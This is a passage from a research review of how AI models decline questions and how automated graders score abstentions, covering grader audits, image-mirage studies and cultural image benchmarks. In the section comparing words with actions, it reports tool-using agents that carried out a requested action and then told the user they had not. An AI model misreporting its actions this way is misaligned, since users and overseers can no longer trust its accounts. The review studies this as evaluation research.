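For the main results, Ahmed and colleagues used two language-model graders. One, based on GPT-4o-mini, receives only the text of the response. Its instructions come from an earlier study in which the image was missing, so it checks whether the response says that the model cannot see an image or needs one. The other, based on GPT-5.5, also receives the question and a caption of at most twelve words for each image shown to the model. Another vision-language model wrote the roughly 14,600 captions, and people verified only about 1,060 of them.

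One question was about the aorta in a CT scan, but the model received a photograph of a whiteboard. The original model replied that the image appeared to be a whiteboard with notes about a database and contained no medical images. Anyone who can see the whiteboard would recognise this as a good response. But the reply doesn't say that an image is missing, so the text-only grader's instructions give little reason to accept it.

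In the preliminary study, the text-only grader often wrongly coded responses as mirages when the caption grader found that the original model had acknowledged a problem with the image. It did so for 171 of 257 such responses (67 per cent) to images from another domain, 134 of 190 (71 per cent) to wrong images from the same domain, and 33 of 136 (24 per cent) to black images, which are closer to what its instructions describe.

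Using captions instead of images caused far fewer errors. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 the actual images for 12,000 responses to black and wrong images, its verdict changed in only 255 cases. It classified 162 of these as mirages only when it had the caption and 93 only when it had the image. Most of the changes involved wrong images from the same domain, where a short caption may fit both the right image and the wrong one, as can easily happen with two chest X-rays.

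### The audit of 420 responses

This test shows that captions are a reasonable substitute for images, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.5 grades correctly with either. To check its grading, Ahmed and colleagues had people rate 420 responses that five versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave to black and wrong images. The sample was split equally among responses that both graders called mirages, neither did, only the text-only grader did, and only the caption grader did. Because this split over-represents disagreements, the researchers later weighted the results by how common each group was.

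Two annotators saw the question, the images and the response, but not the graders' verdicts or which version of the model produced the response. They gave each response one of four labels: a mirage, an acknowledgement of the problem, a response about the image actually shown, or unreadable or empty output. They disagreed on 99 responses, which a third person settled without seeing either label. Only 13 of these disagreements involved black images. Another 46 involved wrong images from the same domain and 40 involved wrong images from another domain, out of 140 responses of each kind.

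After weighting, human raters found mirages in about 25 of every 100 responses, while the text-only grader flagged 49 and the caption grader 39. Each grader caught about 24 of the 25 that raters found, so nearly all of its errors were false alarms. Most false alarms were on wrong images, where raters had coded the responses as acknowledgements, descriptions of the picture or unreadable output. On black images, both graders agreed well with the raters (kappas of .84 and .91).

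The size of the graders' error also depended on which version of the model they were judging. The table gives each version's mirage rate, in per cent. "Matching" is an extra training stage that teaches the model's connecting mechanism to pair questions with the right images.

| Version of the model | People | Text-only grader | Caption grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.4 | 74.1 | 44.8 |
| Matching only | 34.8 | 81.3 | 69.7 |
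| Decline training only | 14.8 | 16.7 | 15.5 |
| Matching, then decline training | 11.8 | 14.5 | 13.9 |
| Decline training, then matching | 22.4 | 58.6 | 51.4 |

The main result holds, since both the human raters and the caption grader found that the full method (fourth row) cut the mirage rate by about 70 per cent. The text-only grader exaggerated the gain, showing a fall of 60 percentage points where the human raters found a fall of 28. It misread many of the original model's free-form replies but few of the trained model's fixed sentences. This difference in error made the comparison between the two models unfair, which a constant error would not have done.

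According to the paper's main text, the human labels preserve the ranking of the five versions, but the figures in its appendix do not support this. People rated the original model worst, while both graders rated the matching-only version worst. The human estimates are too uncertain to establish the exact order. Even so, the caption grader's rates for the matching-only version and for the reversed order (last row) are far above the upper ends of the human ranges, 44 and 34 per cent respectively.

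### Output that nobody can read

Captions cannot explain those two gaps. For the version with the reversed order, GPT-5.5 gave a mirage rate of 51.1 per cent even when it had the images, compared with 22.4 per cent from the human raters. Much of the difference seems to come from how the rubric handles garbled output. Under the rubric, a response to a wrong image counts as a mirage unless it acknowledges the problem or describes the picture. Garbled text does neither, so it counts as a mirage. The human raters had a separate label for garbled text, which the audit counted as "not a mirage".

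When the researchers recounted unreadable output as mirages, the caption grader's kappa with human raters rose from .63 to .84, so much of its apparent error came from a difference in coding rules. The same recount lowered the kappa of GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model they tried with the same rubric, from .79 to .63. That moved it from the best of the three graders to the worst.

The same garbled sentence can count as an answer when the image is wrong and as an abstention when the image is right, although the model has neither answered nor abstained. When the image is right, the rubric counts any response that doesn't answer the question as an abstention. In one experiment, the researchers put a filter in front of the matching-only version of another model, Aya-Vision-8B, to reject unsuitable images. The filter rejected 6 per cent of the right images, but the grader reported abstention on 82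 per cent. The remaining abstentions were cases where the image passed the filter and the grader judged that the response didn't answer the question.

Empty responses raise the same problem. In a side test of five models, Ahmed and colleagues asked 4,751 questions with the image removed. GPT-5.5, here answering questions instead of grading, returned nothing for 79 per cent of them. It also returned nothing for 38 per cent of the questions when it had the image, so the empty responses may not reflect caution. The researchers had capped most models' replies at 128 tokens, which may be the reason. They kept empty output separate from abstentions, which seems right, because running out of space doesn't show that a model could tell it lacked an answer.

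### Sixteen disagreements in a hundred

The clearest comparison comes from text-only models. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested models that can look things up before they answer. They used 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable for the same kinds of reason as those in AbstentionBench. They graded the answers with GPT-4o-mini rather than text matching, which cannot capture the many ways a model can abstain. On average, the nine models abstained on 54.7 per cent of the unanswerable questions without a search tool and 47.7 per cent with one.

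To check the grader, one person coded 100 randomly chosen responses to unanswerable questions. The person and the grader disagreed on 16. In 10 of these, only the grader found an abstention, and in the other 6 only the person did. Xie and colleagues call this a conservative bias and consider it acceptable because it doesn't favour any particular model.

The audit is too small to support much of that. If the grader had no bias in either direction, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 6 would occur about 45 per cent of the time. All 100 responses came from a single model, GPT-4o-mini, which was also the grader, so the audit cannot show whether the grader's errors differ between models. If the bias did differ between models, it would matter, because the grader's abstention rate was four points higher than the person's and the average effect of search was seven points.

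Three language-model graders agreed with one another on abstention 92 per cent of the time on average, compared with 84 per cent agreement with the human rater. This suggests that the graders share some mistakes, which adding more graders wouldn't remove.

The instructions may explain some of the disagreements. Under them, high uncertainty counts as abstention, but a caveat followed by an attempt to answer does not. "Nobody can know for certain, but it will probably be Brazil" fits both descriptions. For answerable questions, the researchers used different instructions, based on the SimpleQA test, under which a hedged answer is correct if it contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it.

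### Comparing words with actions

A grader that reads only the response also can't check whether the response accurately describes what the model did. Liu and colleagues could check this when they tested tool-using agents on text tasks, because they had a log of every action an agent took. For tasks that involved changing something, such as cancelling a booking, they credited an abstention only if the log showed that the agent had not made the change and a GPT-5.4 grader found a refusal or a request for clarification in the agent's final message.

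In 115 runs, or 2.6 per cent of those in which the agent should have abstained, it carried out the action and then claimed that it had not. A grader reading only the agent's message would have passed all of these. The researchers caught 98 by checking the log but missed the other 17, which came from tasks they scored on the message alone. More often, in 17.8 per cent of runs, the agent took no harmful action but never told the user that it was declining. A grader checking only the log would have passed these runs.

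Questions about images leave no such log, so if a model replies that a badge is too blurred to read, the grader needs the photograph to tell whether that is true. Three human raters also checked the quality of the agent tasks, and each approved at least 94 of 100 sampled pairs, but this check did not test the grader.

### Why the error rates differ

The raw figures from these audits are hard to compare because one audit deliberately sampled disagreements and the other sampled at random. The published precision and recall figures allow a fairer comparison. In a representative set of responses, the caption grader would disagree with people about 17 per cent of the time and the text-only grader about 26 per cent. The grader of the search models disagreed 16 per cent of the time, a rate similar to the caption grader's, even though one was grading text and the other images.

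Their errors ran in opposite directions, however. Graders of the image responses found too few acknowledgements of a problem, whereas the grader of the search models found slightly too many abstentions. This is probably because the rubrics treat unclear responses differently. The image rubric counts a response as a mirage unless there is a reason not to, while the search rubric counts caveats and partial answers as abstentions. An accuracy figure such as "84 per cent" therefore doesn't show whether a study overstates or understates how often models decline.

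Some of the disagreement arises because human raters also disagree with each other. When the two annotators in the image study had only to decide whether a response was a mirage, their kappa was .67, only slightly higher than the caption grader's .63 against the final labels. On wrong images, the annotators often differed over whether a response described the picture or something that wasn't in it.

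### When the grader lacks the cultural knowledge

These audits did not test whether a grader knows enough to code answers to cultural questions. A grader can recognise "I don't know what this dress is called" as an abstention without knowing anything about the dress, but to code an answer it may need to know as much as the model it is grading. If the reference answer is "hanbok" and the response is "Joseon-ot", the North Korean name for the same dress, a language model that had never learned that name would mark the response wrong, while a Korean rater would probably accept it.

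The same gap can affect how a grader codes abstentions. If a user shows a model a hanbok and asks which region of Japan it comes from, the model might reply, "This dress is Korean." That reply corrects a false assumption, which AbstentionBench counts as abstaining. A grader that mistook the dress for a kimono would record a factual error instead.

Captions could make this worse. A twelve-word caption might read "a woman in traditional dress", which doesn't help the grader choose between hanbok and kimono. It might also wrongly call the dress a kimono, giving the grader false evidence against a correct response. One word can decide the verdict on a cultural question, so the high agreement between captions and images in the study by Ahmed and colleagues is weak support for using captions with such questions.

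To measure the problem, researchers could have native speakers and outsiders code the same responses. If the grader's verdicts matched the outsiders' but not the native speakers', the likely cause would be missing knowledge. A longer list of accepted answers, written by native speakers, might fix that, but a clearer rubric would not.

### When automated grading is good enough

Automated grading works best when both the reference answer and the response are short and clear. In the preliminary image study, GPT-5.5 and GPT-4o-mini graded the accuracy of the same responses to the right images, 390 from the original model and 390 from the model after decline training. The original model tends to write full sentences, and GPT-5.5 marked 57.7 per cent of its responses correct, compared with 52.8 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. After decline training, the model replies with a few words, such as "beer"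 when asked what type of drink the image shows. GPT-5.5 marked 55.9 per cent of these responses correct and GPT-4o-mini 56.4 per cent, a difference of about two responses.

That small change in agreement altered the conclusion. Decline training slightly lowered accuracy when GPT-5.5 graded the answers, but raised it when GPT-4o-mini did. For questions with answers like "jebena" or "Kaffa", researchers can reduce this problem by asking models to reply with only a name. But this also discourages the hedges and explanations that show how sure a model is, so it is better suited to studying what models know than when they decline.

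### What a human audit has to sample

A random sample of responses may contain too few abstentions to check how a grader codes them. The original Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed to answer only 2.6 per cent of questions about the right images, so 100 random responses would contain two or three cases. An audit needs to sample separately from the responses that the grader codes as answers and those it codes as abstentions, and then weight the results, as Ahmed and colleagues did. An independent phrase search would also help to find abstentions that the grader missed and answers that merely sound like refusals.

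The sample should also cover every model and training stage that the study compares, because the text-only grader's error was large before decline training and small after it. Hedged answers and unreadable output each need their own label and enough cases in the sample.

Finally, the audit must include questions that the model should have answered. Neither audit did, since all 420 responses in the image study were to black or wrong images and all 100 in the search study were to unanswerable questions. As a result, nobody has checked by hand the finding that decline training raised the share of questions left unanswered when the image was right from 2.6 to 14.8 per cent, although this increase is the method's main drawback.

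## What models do with open questions about culture

Vision-language models are often wrong when they have to name a dish, a garment or a ritual in their own words. On several large tests of this kind, the best model's score ranged from about 25 to 61 per cent. These scores don't show how often the model answered falsely and how often it declined, because researchers have usually counted both as failures. Few studies of cultural images report human-coded counts of correct answers, false answers and refusals. CUS-QA used human raters, but its labels merge refusals with false names, and the other main studies don't separate the two in their headline results either. These studies are more informative about the kinds of wrong answers that models give.

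### Questions from people who know the answers

Nayak, Jain and colleagues, whose collection includes the jebena question, ran one of the early tests in 2024. They first had GPT-4 write the questions, but it answered more than 90 per cent of them correctly for countries such as India, Germany and Poland, and many needed only a rough understanding of the picture. So they recruited people from 11 countries to write harder ones.

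Eleven models answered the new questions in free-form text, and GPT-4 marked each response by comparing it with one to five reference answers. In a check on three of the models, GPT-4's marks agreed with human judgements 73 to 79 per cent of the time. GPT-4o scored highest, with an average of 61.4 per cent correct, and InternVL 1.5, the best open model, scored 46.2 per cent. The paper's text gives GPT-4o's range across countries as 43 to 72 per cent, but its table lists 76.4 per cent for Brazil. GPT-4o's lowest scores were for Nigeria (43.3 per cent) and Rwanda (46.4 per cent).

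Part of that gap comes from the reference answers. Jain and colleagues also estimated how well people would do by grading each annotator's answer against the others' answers to the same question. People scored lowest for the same two countries, Rwanda (56.1 per cent) and Nigeria (61.8 per cent). When a question asked for the local name of something people were beating, Nigerian annotators wrote "Ìlù", "Igba" and "drums". The first two are drums from Yoruba and Igbo culture, so a model that gave the name used in a third community could be right and still be marked wrong. Even so, GPT-4o scored about 10 points below people for Rwanda and 18 points below them for Nigeria, so disagreement among annotators doesn't explain the whole gap.

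Five people also rated three models' answers to the Indian questions. Their scale had one grade for completely correct answers, three for answers that were correct but too general or imprecise, and one for completely incorrect answers. It had no grade for declining, so the raters would presumably have graded "I don't know" as completely incorrect, the same as a false name.

*Afri-MCQA* compares free-form answers with multiple choice. Native speakers wrote about 7,500 questions and answers in 15 African languages and English, using their own photographs where they could. The prompt included the country each picture came from. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 78 per cent of the English questions correctly with four options and 38 per cent without options. Smaller open models fell from 50–59 per cent to 9–24 per cent.

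Lucky guesses account for little of Gemini's fall. If it guessed at random among the four options whenever it didn't know, a score of 78 per cent would mean it knew about 71 per cent of the answers, since 0.71 + 0.29 × 0.25 is about 0.78. That leaves 33 points of the fall unexplained. In some cases the model probably recognised a name it could not have produced, or ruled out the implausible options. In others it may have given a reasonable answer that the grader rejected.

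In *Afri-MCQA*, GPT-4o-mini graded the free-form answers and scored every model higher in English than in the African languages. Bilingual speakers checked 50 questions in each of eight languages, accepting valid alternatives to the reference answer, and found that Gemini did better in the African languages. The sample was small, but a grader that is weaker in Tigrinya or Igbo than a native speaker could easily miss correct answers in those languages. The paper's main results give only accuracy, so the 62 per cent of English questions that Gemini missed could be any mixture of errors and abstentions.

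### Regional gaps

*GIMMICK*, by Schneider, Holtermann and colleagues, covers far more countries, drawing on UNESCO's records of festivals, crafts, rituals and other traditions in 144 of them. GPT-4o wrote questions from the descriptions in these records, and trained annotators from six world regions discarded any that were unclear, needed no cultural knowledge or did not depend on the picture. This left 2,233 questions about images.

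GPT-4o, which wrote the questions, was the best of the 20 vision-language models tested, but it answered only 25.4 per cent of them correctly. It could get its own questions wrong because it had the UNESCO description when it wrote them but not when it answered them. It scored 31.6 per cent on questions about Western Europe and North America. The largest open models, with 72 to 78 billion parameters, averaged 24.0 per cent on those questions and 9.3 per cent on questions about sub-Saharan Africa.

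A response counted as correct only if it began with the reference answer, so "I'm not sure, but saffron" would fail even if saffron was right. When Schneider and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the responses instead, scores rose but the regional pattern remained. The gap between regions shrank on easier tasks, such as choosing a tradition's region of origin from a list. Naming the country in the prompt also helped, especially for regions where models did badly, which suggests that models had some relevant knowledge that the picture alone did not bring out.

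The models failed roughly 91 per cent of the African questions. Under this scoring rule, a model that declined to answer most of those questions would get the same 9 per cent as one that invented an answer each time. The difference would matter to a user in Kenya, who would find the first model unhelpful but could be misled by the second.

### Placing a museum object

*Pothen* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models a task closer to a curator's, showing them photographs of 750 objects from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and the Getty and asking for each object's title, culture, period, place of origin and creator. The objects were ceramics, paintings, metalwork and sculptures from the Americas, the ancient Mediterranean, Europe and East Asia. The museums' catalogue records served as reference answers. The models were mostly small or inexpensive, such as GPT-5.4-mini and Claude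 Haiku 4.5, so the results don't describe the strongest systems of late 2026.

The models produced 6,542 usable outputs, and an automated grader based on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash judged five fields in each. On average it accepted 44.0 per cent of the fields, but it accepted all five in only 393 outputs (6.0 per cent), with individual models ranging from 2.1 to 7.9 per cent. Three of the researchers also checked a sample by hand. In the 584 outputs with complete human labels, they accepted all five fields in 4.3 per cent, and the grader in 4.6 per cent. These raters were not specialists in the cultures concerned, so their labels show whether an answer agrees with the catalogue, not whether the catalogue is right.

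The models still got all five fields right for more objects than the 0.6 to 3.1 per cent expected if success in one field were unrelated to success in another. Jiang and colleagues infer that models know a few objects as a whole. A simpler explanation could also be that culture and origin are nearly the same fact for many objects, and that a typical Greek vase is easy to place in several fields at once. When asked to identify the specific objects if it could, GPT-4.1-mini claimed to recognise only 16 of the 750, and the researchers could confirm only three of those.

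The regional pattern differs from the one in *GIMMICK*. Models scored highest when identifying the culture of East Asian objects (55 to 84 per cent) and lowest for objects from the Americas (23 to 51 per cent). Some American potters worked in European styles, so a model that recognises Western objects well may still be unable to tell an American one from a French one.

### Blank fields and the answer "unknown"

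Of the 750 museum objects, 78 have no recorded period, 114 have no recorded place of origin and 126 have no recorded creator. For these blank fields, there is no correct answer to compare with the model's, so Jiang and colleagues gave a point for any expression of uncertainty and none for a definite answer. The prompt had told the models to mark uncertain fields with words such as "possibly" or to write "not sure". The table applies the scoring rules to three possible answers about the maker of a dish.

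| The museum record | "Union Porcelain Works" | "Possibly Union Porcelain Works" | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| names Union Porcelain Works | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| names another maker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| lists the maker as unknown | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| is blank | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The middle column is never lower than the first, so a model that added "possibly" to every answer would lose no points and gain one for every blank field. The models scored 65.1 per cent on blank fields and 42.1 per cent on the others, but the higher score partly reflects how often they follow an instruction to hedge. It doesn't show whether they hedge more often when they are wrong.

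Some blanks also reflect how a museum keeps its records, rather than whether anyone could know the answer. All 126 records without a creator come from the Metropolitan Museum, while the Getty always fills in that field, even if only with "unknown". A model that confidently gave an object's true origin would get no credit if the museum had left that field empty.

These rules make the creator scores especially hard to interpret. The records list the maker only as unknown in 201 cases and leave it blank in 126. A model that wrote "unknown" for every object would score at least 43.6 per cent, while the best of the nine models scored 42.4 per cent from the photographs. For objects with a named maker, GPT-4.1-mini was right 15.6 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4-mini 13.5 per cent.

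Most of the correct creator answers in Jiang and colleagues' study did not identify anyone. GPT-4.1-mini got roughly 273 right, but only about 66 of these were for objects with a named maker. This weakens the paper's conclusion that knowing the maker does not lead a model to the right culture or period, which Jiang and colleagues infer from the finding that 84 per cent of correct creator answers came with a mistake in another field.

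The clearest abstention figures in *Pothen* come from a test without images. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-mini received only the museum's name and the object's title, which ranged from informative ("Wakizashi", a Japanese short sword) to uninformative ("Bowl"). They abstained on 50 to 61 per cent of the culture, period and origin fields. GPT-4.1-mini named the right culture for 31.5 per cent of all objects, but its attempted accuracy, the share of its attempted answers that were correct, was 63.4 per cent. For GPT-5.4-mini the two figures were 36.9 and 75.3 per cent. Most of the culture answers the models gave were therefore correct, and the lower figures reflect abstentions as well as errors.

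The objects the models declined to place were somewhat harder than those they attempted. When given photographs, the same models identified the culture of 51 to 52 per cent of the objects they had previously declined and 66 to 70 per cent of those they had attempted. However, a title like "Bowl" gives a model an obvious reason to abstain that a photograph of a bowl may not.

### Naming a better-known neighbour

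Many wrong answers name something that looks similar but comes from another, often more famous, tradition. One object in *Pothen* is a butter pat, a small dish for butter, which Union Porcelain Works made in the United States in 1885. GPT-4.1-mini called it French and eighteenth-century, Qwen-VL-Max called it Japanese and Pixtral-12B called it Chinese. All three countries are famous for porcelain. GPT-4.1-mini also attributed an American celery vase to a Dutch Delftware workshop. In both cases, the models seem to have judged the object by its style, which the American makers may well have borrowed.

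A model can identify an object's culture correctly and still get its period wrong. Qwen3-VL-Plus and Claude Haiku 4.5 both recognized a basin from 1825–1845 as Chinese, but Qwen3-VL-Plus dated it to the reign of the Guangxu emperor, which began in 1875, and Claude Haiku 4.5 dated it to the Kangxi period, which ended in 1722. A rater who checked only the culture would have marked both answers correct.

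Jain and colleagues give further examples from GPT-4o. It misidentified a figure of Garuda, the bird-like being of Hindu and Buddhist tradition, as a Tibetan snow lion, and a traditional Iranian storyteller as a dervish. They also list as an error its answer that Turks drink tea from a "tulip glass", because the reference answer was "slim-waisted glass" and a tulip glass commonly holds beer. This last error is debatable, since English speakers often describe Turkish tea glasses as tulip-shaped, and a Turkish rater might have accepted the answer.

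Irawan, Hanif and colleagues report a larger set of wrong answers in *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists*. They asked 14 model configurations for the name and country of origin of 243 dishes, garments and musical instruments from 57 countries. They then added misleading cues to the pictures, such as another country's flag. When GPT-5 gave a wrong country other than the one the cue indicated, it chose India 9.1 per cent of the time, China 6.7 per cent and Japan 3.0 per cent. If such guesses were spread evenly over the 57 countries, each would get less than 2 per cent. India and China were also among the three most common wrong guesses for every other model. Irawan and colleagues suggest that pictures from these countries are over-represented in the training data, but did not test this.

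Such a guess may be the most sensible one if the model has to name a country, but it becomes a problem when nothing in the answer shows that it is a guess.

### Following a flag

The misleading cues made the models much less accurate. In the simplest version, Irawan and colleagues pasted a small flag into the top right corner of the picture, a landmark into the bottom left, or both. Neither took up more than a fifth of the picture's width or height. The flag lowered accuracy by up to 18.4 per cent and the landmark by up to 6.9 per cent. In another version, they used an image generator to blend the flag or landmark naturally into the scene. This lowered accuracy by 17.3 per cent on average, about twice the average for pasted cues. The cues lowered accuracy more for naming the country than for naming the object.

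To find out whether the cue caused the errors, the researchers measured what share of the wrong answers named the country the cue suggested. This share was higher for models and regions with lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.76). Models seem to have relied more on the flag when they could tell less from the object itself.

Some of Gemini's written reasoning fits this explanation. Shown a garment next to the flag of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the model described the style as West or Central African, favoured the country on the flag, and then searched for a Congolese name for the garment. Shown an embroidered blouse with a Romanian flag and the parliament building in Bucharest, it concluded "Definitely Romania". Both answers were wrong. When a landmark appeared without a flag, the model sometimes concluded that the building was unrelated to the object and examined the object again.

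In ordinary photographs, a flag is often good evidence of where something comes from, and Schneider and colleagues found that telling models the country improved their answers. Relying on the flag is a mistake when the object itself indicates somewhere else. Irawan and colleagues also noticed that Gemini often expressed doubt partway through its reasoning, such as "Am I correct? I am not sure", before giving a wrong answer. The prompt asked for a name and a country and did not mention declining, so Gemini had no obvious way to include the doubt in its answer. Kirichenko and colleagues saw text-only reasoning models similarly express doubt while reasoning and then leave it out of their answers.

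### Accepting a false statement after a true one

*Once Correct, Still Wrong* tests whether a model that seems to recognise something can also reject plausible alternatives. The researchers collected 9,990 pictures from 17 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. For each picture, GPT-4.1 wrote one true statement and two false ones, and the models judged each statement separately as true or false. One picture shows a khanjar, a traditional dagger. The true statement identifies it correctly, while one false statement describes it as a ceremonial sword for dances and the other as a hunting knife for outdoor survival.

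The counterfactual hallucination rate is the share of pictures for which a model accepts at least one false statement, among those for which it accepted the true one:

rate = *P*(accepts at least one false statement | accepts the true statement)

The table gives percentages for statements in English and in Arabic dialects (the average of Egyptian and Levantine). Fanar and AIN are models with extra training in Arabic. The last column, which is not from the paper, gives the rate expected if judgements were independent of each other, calculated as 1 minus the square of the share of false statements rejected.

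| Model | Language | True statements accepted | False statements rejected | Hallucination rate | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | English | 93 | 94 | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Dialects | 88 | 90 | 17 | 19 |
| Gemma-3-27B | English | 94 | 88 | 19 | 23 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Dialects | 93 | 79 | 32 | 38 |
| Fanar | English | 94 | 93 | 12 | 14 |
| Fanar | Dialects | 71 | 92 | 15 | 15 |
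| AIN | English | 93 | 91 | 14 | 17 |
| AIN | Dialects | 97 | 38 | 79 | 86 |

In the dialects, AIN accepted 97 per cent of the true statements but also 62 per cent of the false ones, so much of its success on the true statements came from a tendency to answer "true". Fanar has the opposite tendency. Its rate in the dialects is low, but it also rejected 29 per cent of the true statements. *Once Correct, Still Wrong* therefore warns that a low rate may reflect general caution rather than a better understanding of the picture.

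The last two columns are close, which suggests that models were only slightly less likely to accept the false statements when they had accepted the true one. Fanar in the dialects is the best test of this, because it rejected enough true statements that the two figures could have differed, but they are equal.

The lowest rates are also uncertain. Two people who checked a sample of the statements against the pictures agreed on only about 78 per cent of them, so some of the "false" statements may be defensible. Asking models for an answer followed by a reason usually lowered the rate, and cut AIN's from 79 to 43 per cent in the dialects. Asking for the reasoning first often raised it, and increased Fanar's from 15 to 39 per cent. Gemma-3-27B, however, had its lowest rates in every language when it reasoned first, although the abstract describes the increase as consistent.

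### When the question is the problem

A model may also answer a cultural question wrongly because it does not understand what the user wants. Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Leave Unsaid*, collected 653 real questions from Korean online forums, each with at least one picture. Many are as vague as "How do I remove this?" About 24 per cent require specifically Korean knowledge. The researchers had discarded questions that older models could answer easily, so low scores partly reflect this selection. GPT-5-mini graded the free-form responses against checklists. A language model had drafted the checklists from the forum users' answers, and Korean speakers had corrected them.

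GPT-5.1 wrote a more explicit version of each question, and people checked these versions. GPT-5 scored 48.0 per cent on the original questions and 57.6 per cent on the explicit ones, while GPT-5 Nano's score rose from 21.2 to 43.0 per cent. The models' knowledge of Korea was the same in both tests, so their failures on the original questions came partly from the wording and cannot all be attributed to missing knowledge.

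Rewriting the questions more clearly also exposed gaps in the models' cultural knowledge. Choi and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet assign a main cause to every imperfect response from six models. The number of imperfect responses fell from 3,164 to 2,834 after the rewriting, but the share Claude attributed to missing cultural knowledge rose from 12.7 to 19.0 per cent, or from about 400 responses to about 540. Models that misunderstood an original question probably failed before they needed the Korean fact. In one example, models took orange bags beside a rural road for safety markers or wasp traps. Korean drivers would recognise them as sandbags for snowy weather.

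This evidence has two weaknesses. Claude assigned a single cause to each error and people did not check those labels, so part of the increase could come from how it classified errors with several causes. The rewriting also added information to the questions, which may explain some of the improvement. One user had asked whether there were more baby dragons than the three in the picture. The new version named the video game, *Genshin Impact*, and the quest in which the dragons appear, so the models did not have to recognise them from the picture. Vo and colleagues gave similar help when they wrote the subject's name into the question.

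A careful assistant might respond to "How do I remove this?" by asking what the user means. But the checklists consist of facts that the answer should contain, so a model that asked for clarification would normally score zero, the same as one that confidently explained how to remove the wrong thing.

### Where the declined questions go

Most of the studies score "I don't know" the same as a false answer, but others treat it differently.

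| Study | Source of the questions | Response format | Main grading method | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | people from 11 countries | free-form | GPT-4 | no separate category |
| *Afri-MCQA* | native speakers | free-form and multiple choice | GPT-4o-mini for free-form | no separate category |
| Schneider and colleagues | GPT-4o, checked by people | free-form | text match | wrong |
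| Jiang and colleagues | museum records | five free-form fields | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | wrong, unless the record is blank or lists the maker as unknown |
| Irawan and colleagues | one fixed request | free-form name and country | text match | wrong |
| *Once Correct, Still Wrong* | GPT-4.1 | true or false | comparison with the key | not an option |
| Choi and colleagues | Korean forum users | free-form | GPT-5-mini with a checklist | normally zero |

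Accuracy figures sometimes leave out policy refusals. *Pothen* excludes 116 outputs from three Qwen models that the provider's safety filter blocked, but reports their number separately.

Multiple-choice tests hide the most about what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. Suppose two models each know 40 of 100 answers. When they don't know, one tends to decline and the other makes something up. With four options and no way to decline, both have to guess on the remaining 60 questions and score about 55. In free-form text, the first might give 40 correct answers, 10 wrong ones and 50 abstentions, and the second 40 correct answers and 60 wrong ones. The multiple-choice score makes both models look more knowledgeable than they are and hides the difference in how often they give wrong answers, which would matter most to a user.

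True-or-false questions have the same limitation, and they also leave no way to express uncertainty. A model that has never encountered a khanjar still has to answer "true" or "false", so Fanar's many rejections of true statements could reflect either uncertainty or mistaken beliefs. One statement in that test was that star anise is common in Middle Eastern cooking and visible in a chicken biryani. Qwen3-VL-32B identified the star anise but, when it reasoned first, answered "false" on the grounds that the spice is more typical of South and East Asia. In a free-form answer, it could have accepted that star anise was visible and questioned whether it is common in Middle Eastern cooking.

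A free-form format helps only if someone records the abstentions. Jiang and colleagues have released their models' predictions, so raters could sort the 6,542 outputs into correct, wrong, hedged and declined answers without rerunning the models.

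## Factual benchmarks that count declining separately

Some tests of factual knowledge have a separate grade for questions a model declines. Many borrow their grades from SimpleQA, a text-only test of 4,326 short questions, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, kept only questions to which two people had independently found the same answer. Researchers have since used similar grades for questions about images.

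### Correct, incorrect and not attempted

A language model grades each SimpleQA response as correct, incorrect or "not attempted". A response is correct if it contains the full reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. It is incorrect if any part contradicts the reference answer, and "not attempted" if it neither gives the full answer nor contradicts it. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with two of the grades.

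Hedging doesn't change the grade of a complete answer. If the question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, "most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" is correct, and a hedged guess at two other names is incorrect. Hedging does change the grade of an incomplete answer. "Malia" alone is incorrect, but if the model names Malia and adds that it isn't sure about the other daughter, the response is graded "not attempted". Approximating a number has a similar effect. If the reference answer is 120,000, "100,000" is incorrect but "around 100,000" is "not attempted".

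*SimpleVQA* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies almost the same rules to 2,025 questions about images, half in Chinese and half in English. *VisualSimpleQA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) has 500 questions and a narrower third grade, "refusal", which requires an explicit statement that the model cannot answer. A response that merely leaves something out is graded incorrect. The table applies both sets of rules to the photograph of the Ethiopian coffee pot.

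| Response | SimpleQA and SimpleVQA | VisualSimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| "A jebena." | correct | correct |
| "It may be a jebena, though I'm not sure." | correct | correct |
| "It may be a dallah, though I'm not sure." | incorrect | incorrect |
| "A jebena or a dallah." | incorrect | incorrect |
| "A traditional Ethiopian coffee pot." | not attempted | incorrect |
| "I can't tell what this pot is called." | not attempted | refusal |

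The fifth response matters most for cultural questions, where models often give a general description instead of the local name. A model that does this would look cautious on SimpleVQA but inaccurate on VisualSimpleQA. "Not attempted" is also a wider category than abstention because it includes answers that are true but too vague.

### How often models declined questions about images

In SimpleVQA, 15 of the 18 models left fewer than 11 per cent of the questions unattempted, and every model got at least 39 per cent wrong. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, with 52.8 per cent correct, 41.2 per cent wrong and 6.0 per cent not attempted.

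Cheng and colleagues also put the questions to eight models without the images. Claude 3.5 Sonnet left 91 per cent unattempted, GPT-4o 63 per cent and Gemini 2.0 Flash only 32 per cent. Gemini answered 61 per cent of the questions wrongly. With the images, all three models had left between 6 and 10 per cent unattempted, so those rates did not predict how much the models would differ without them.

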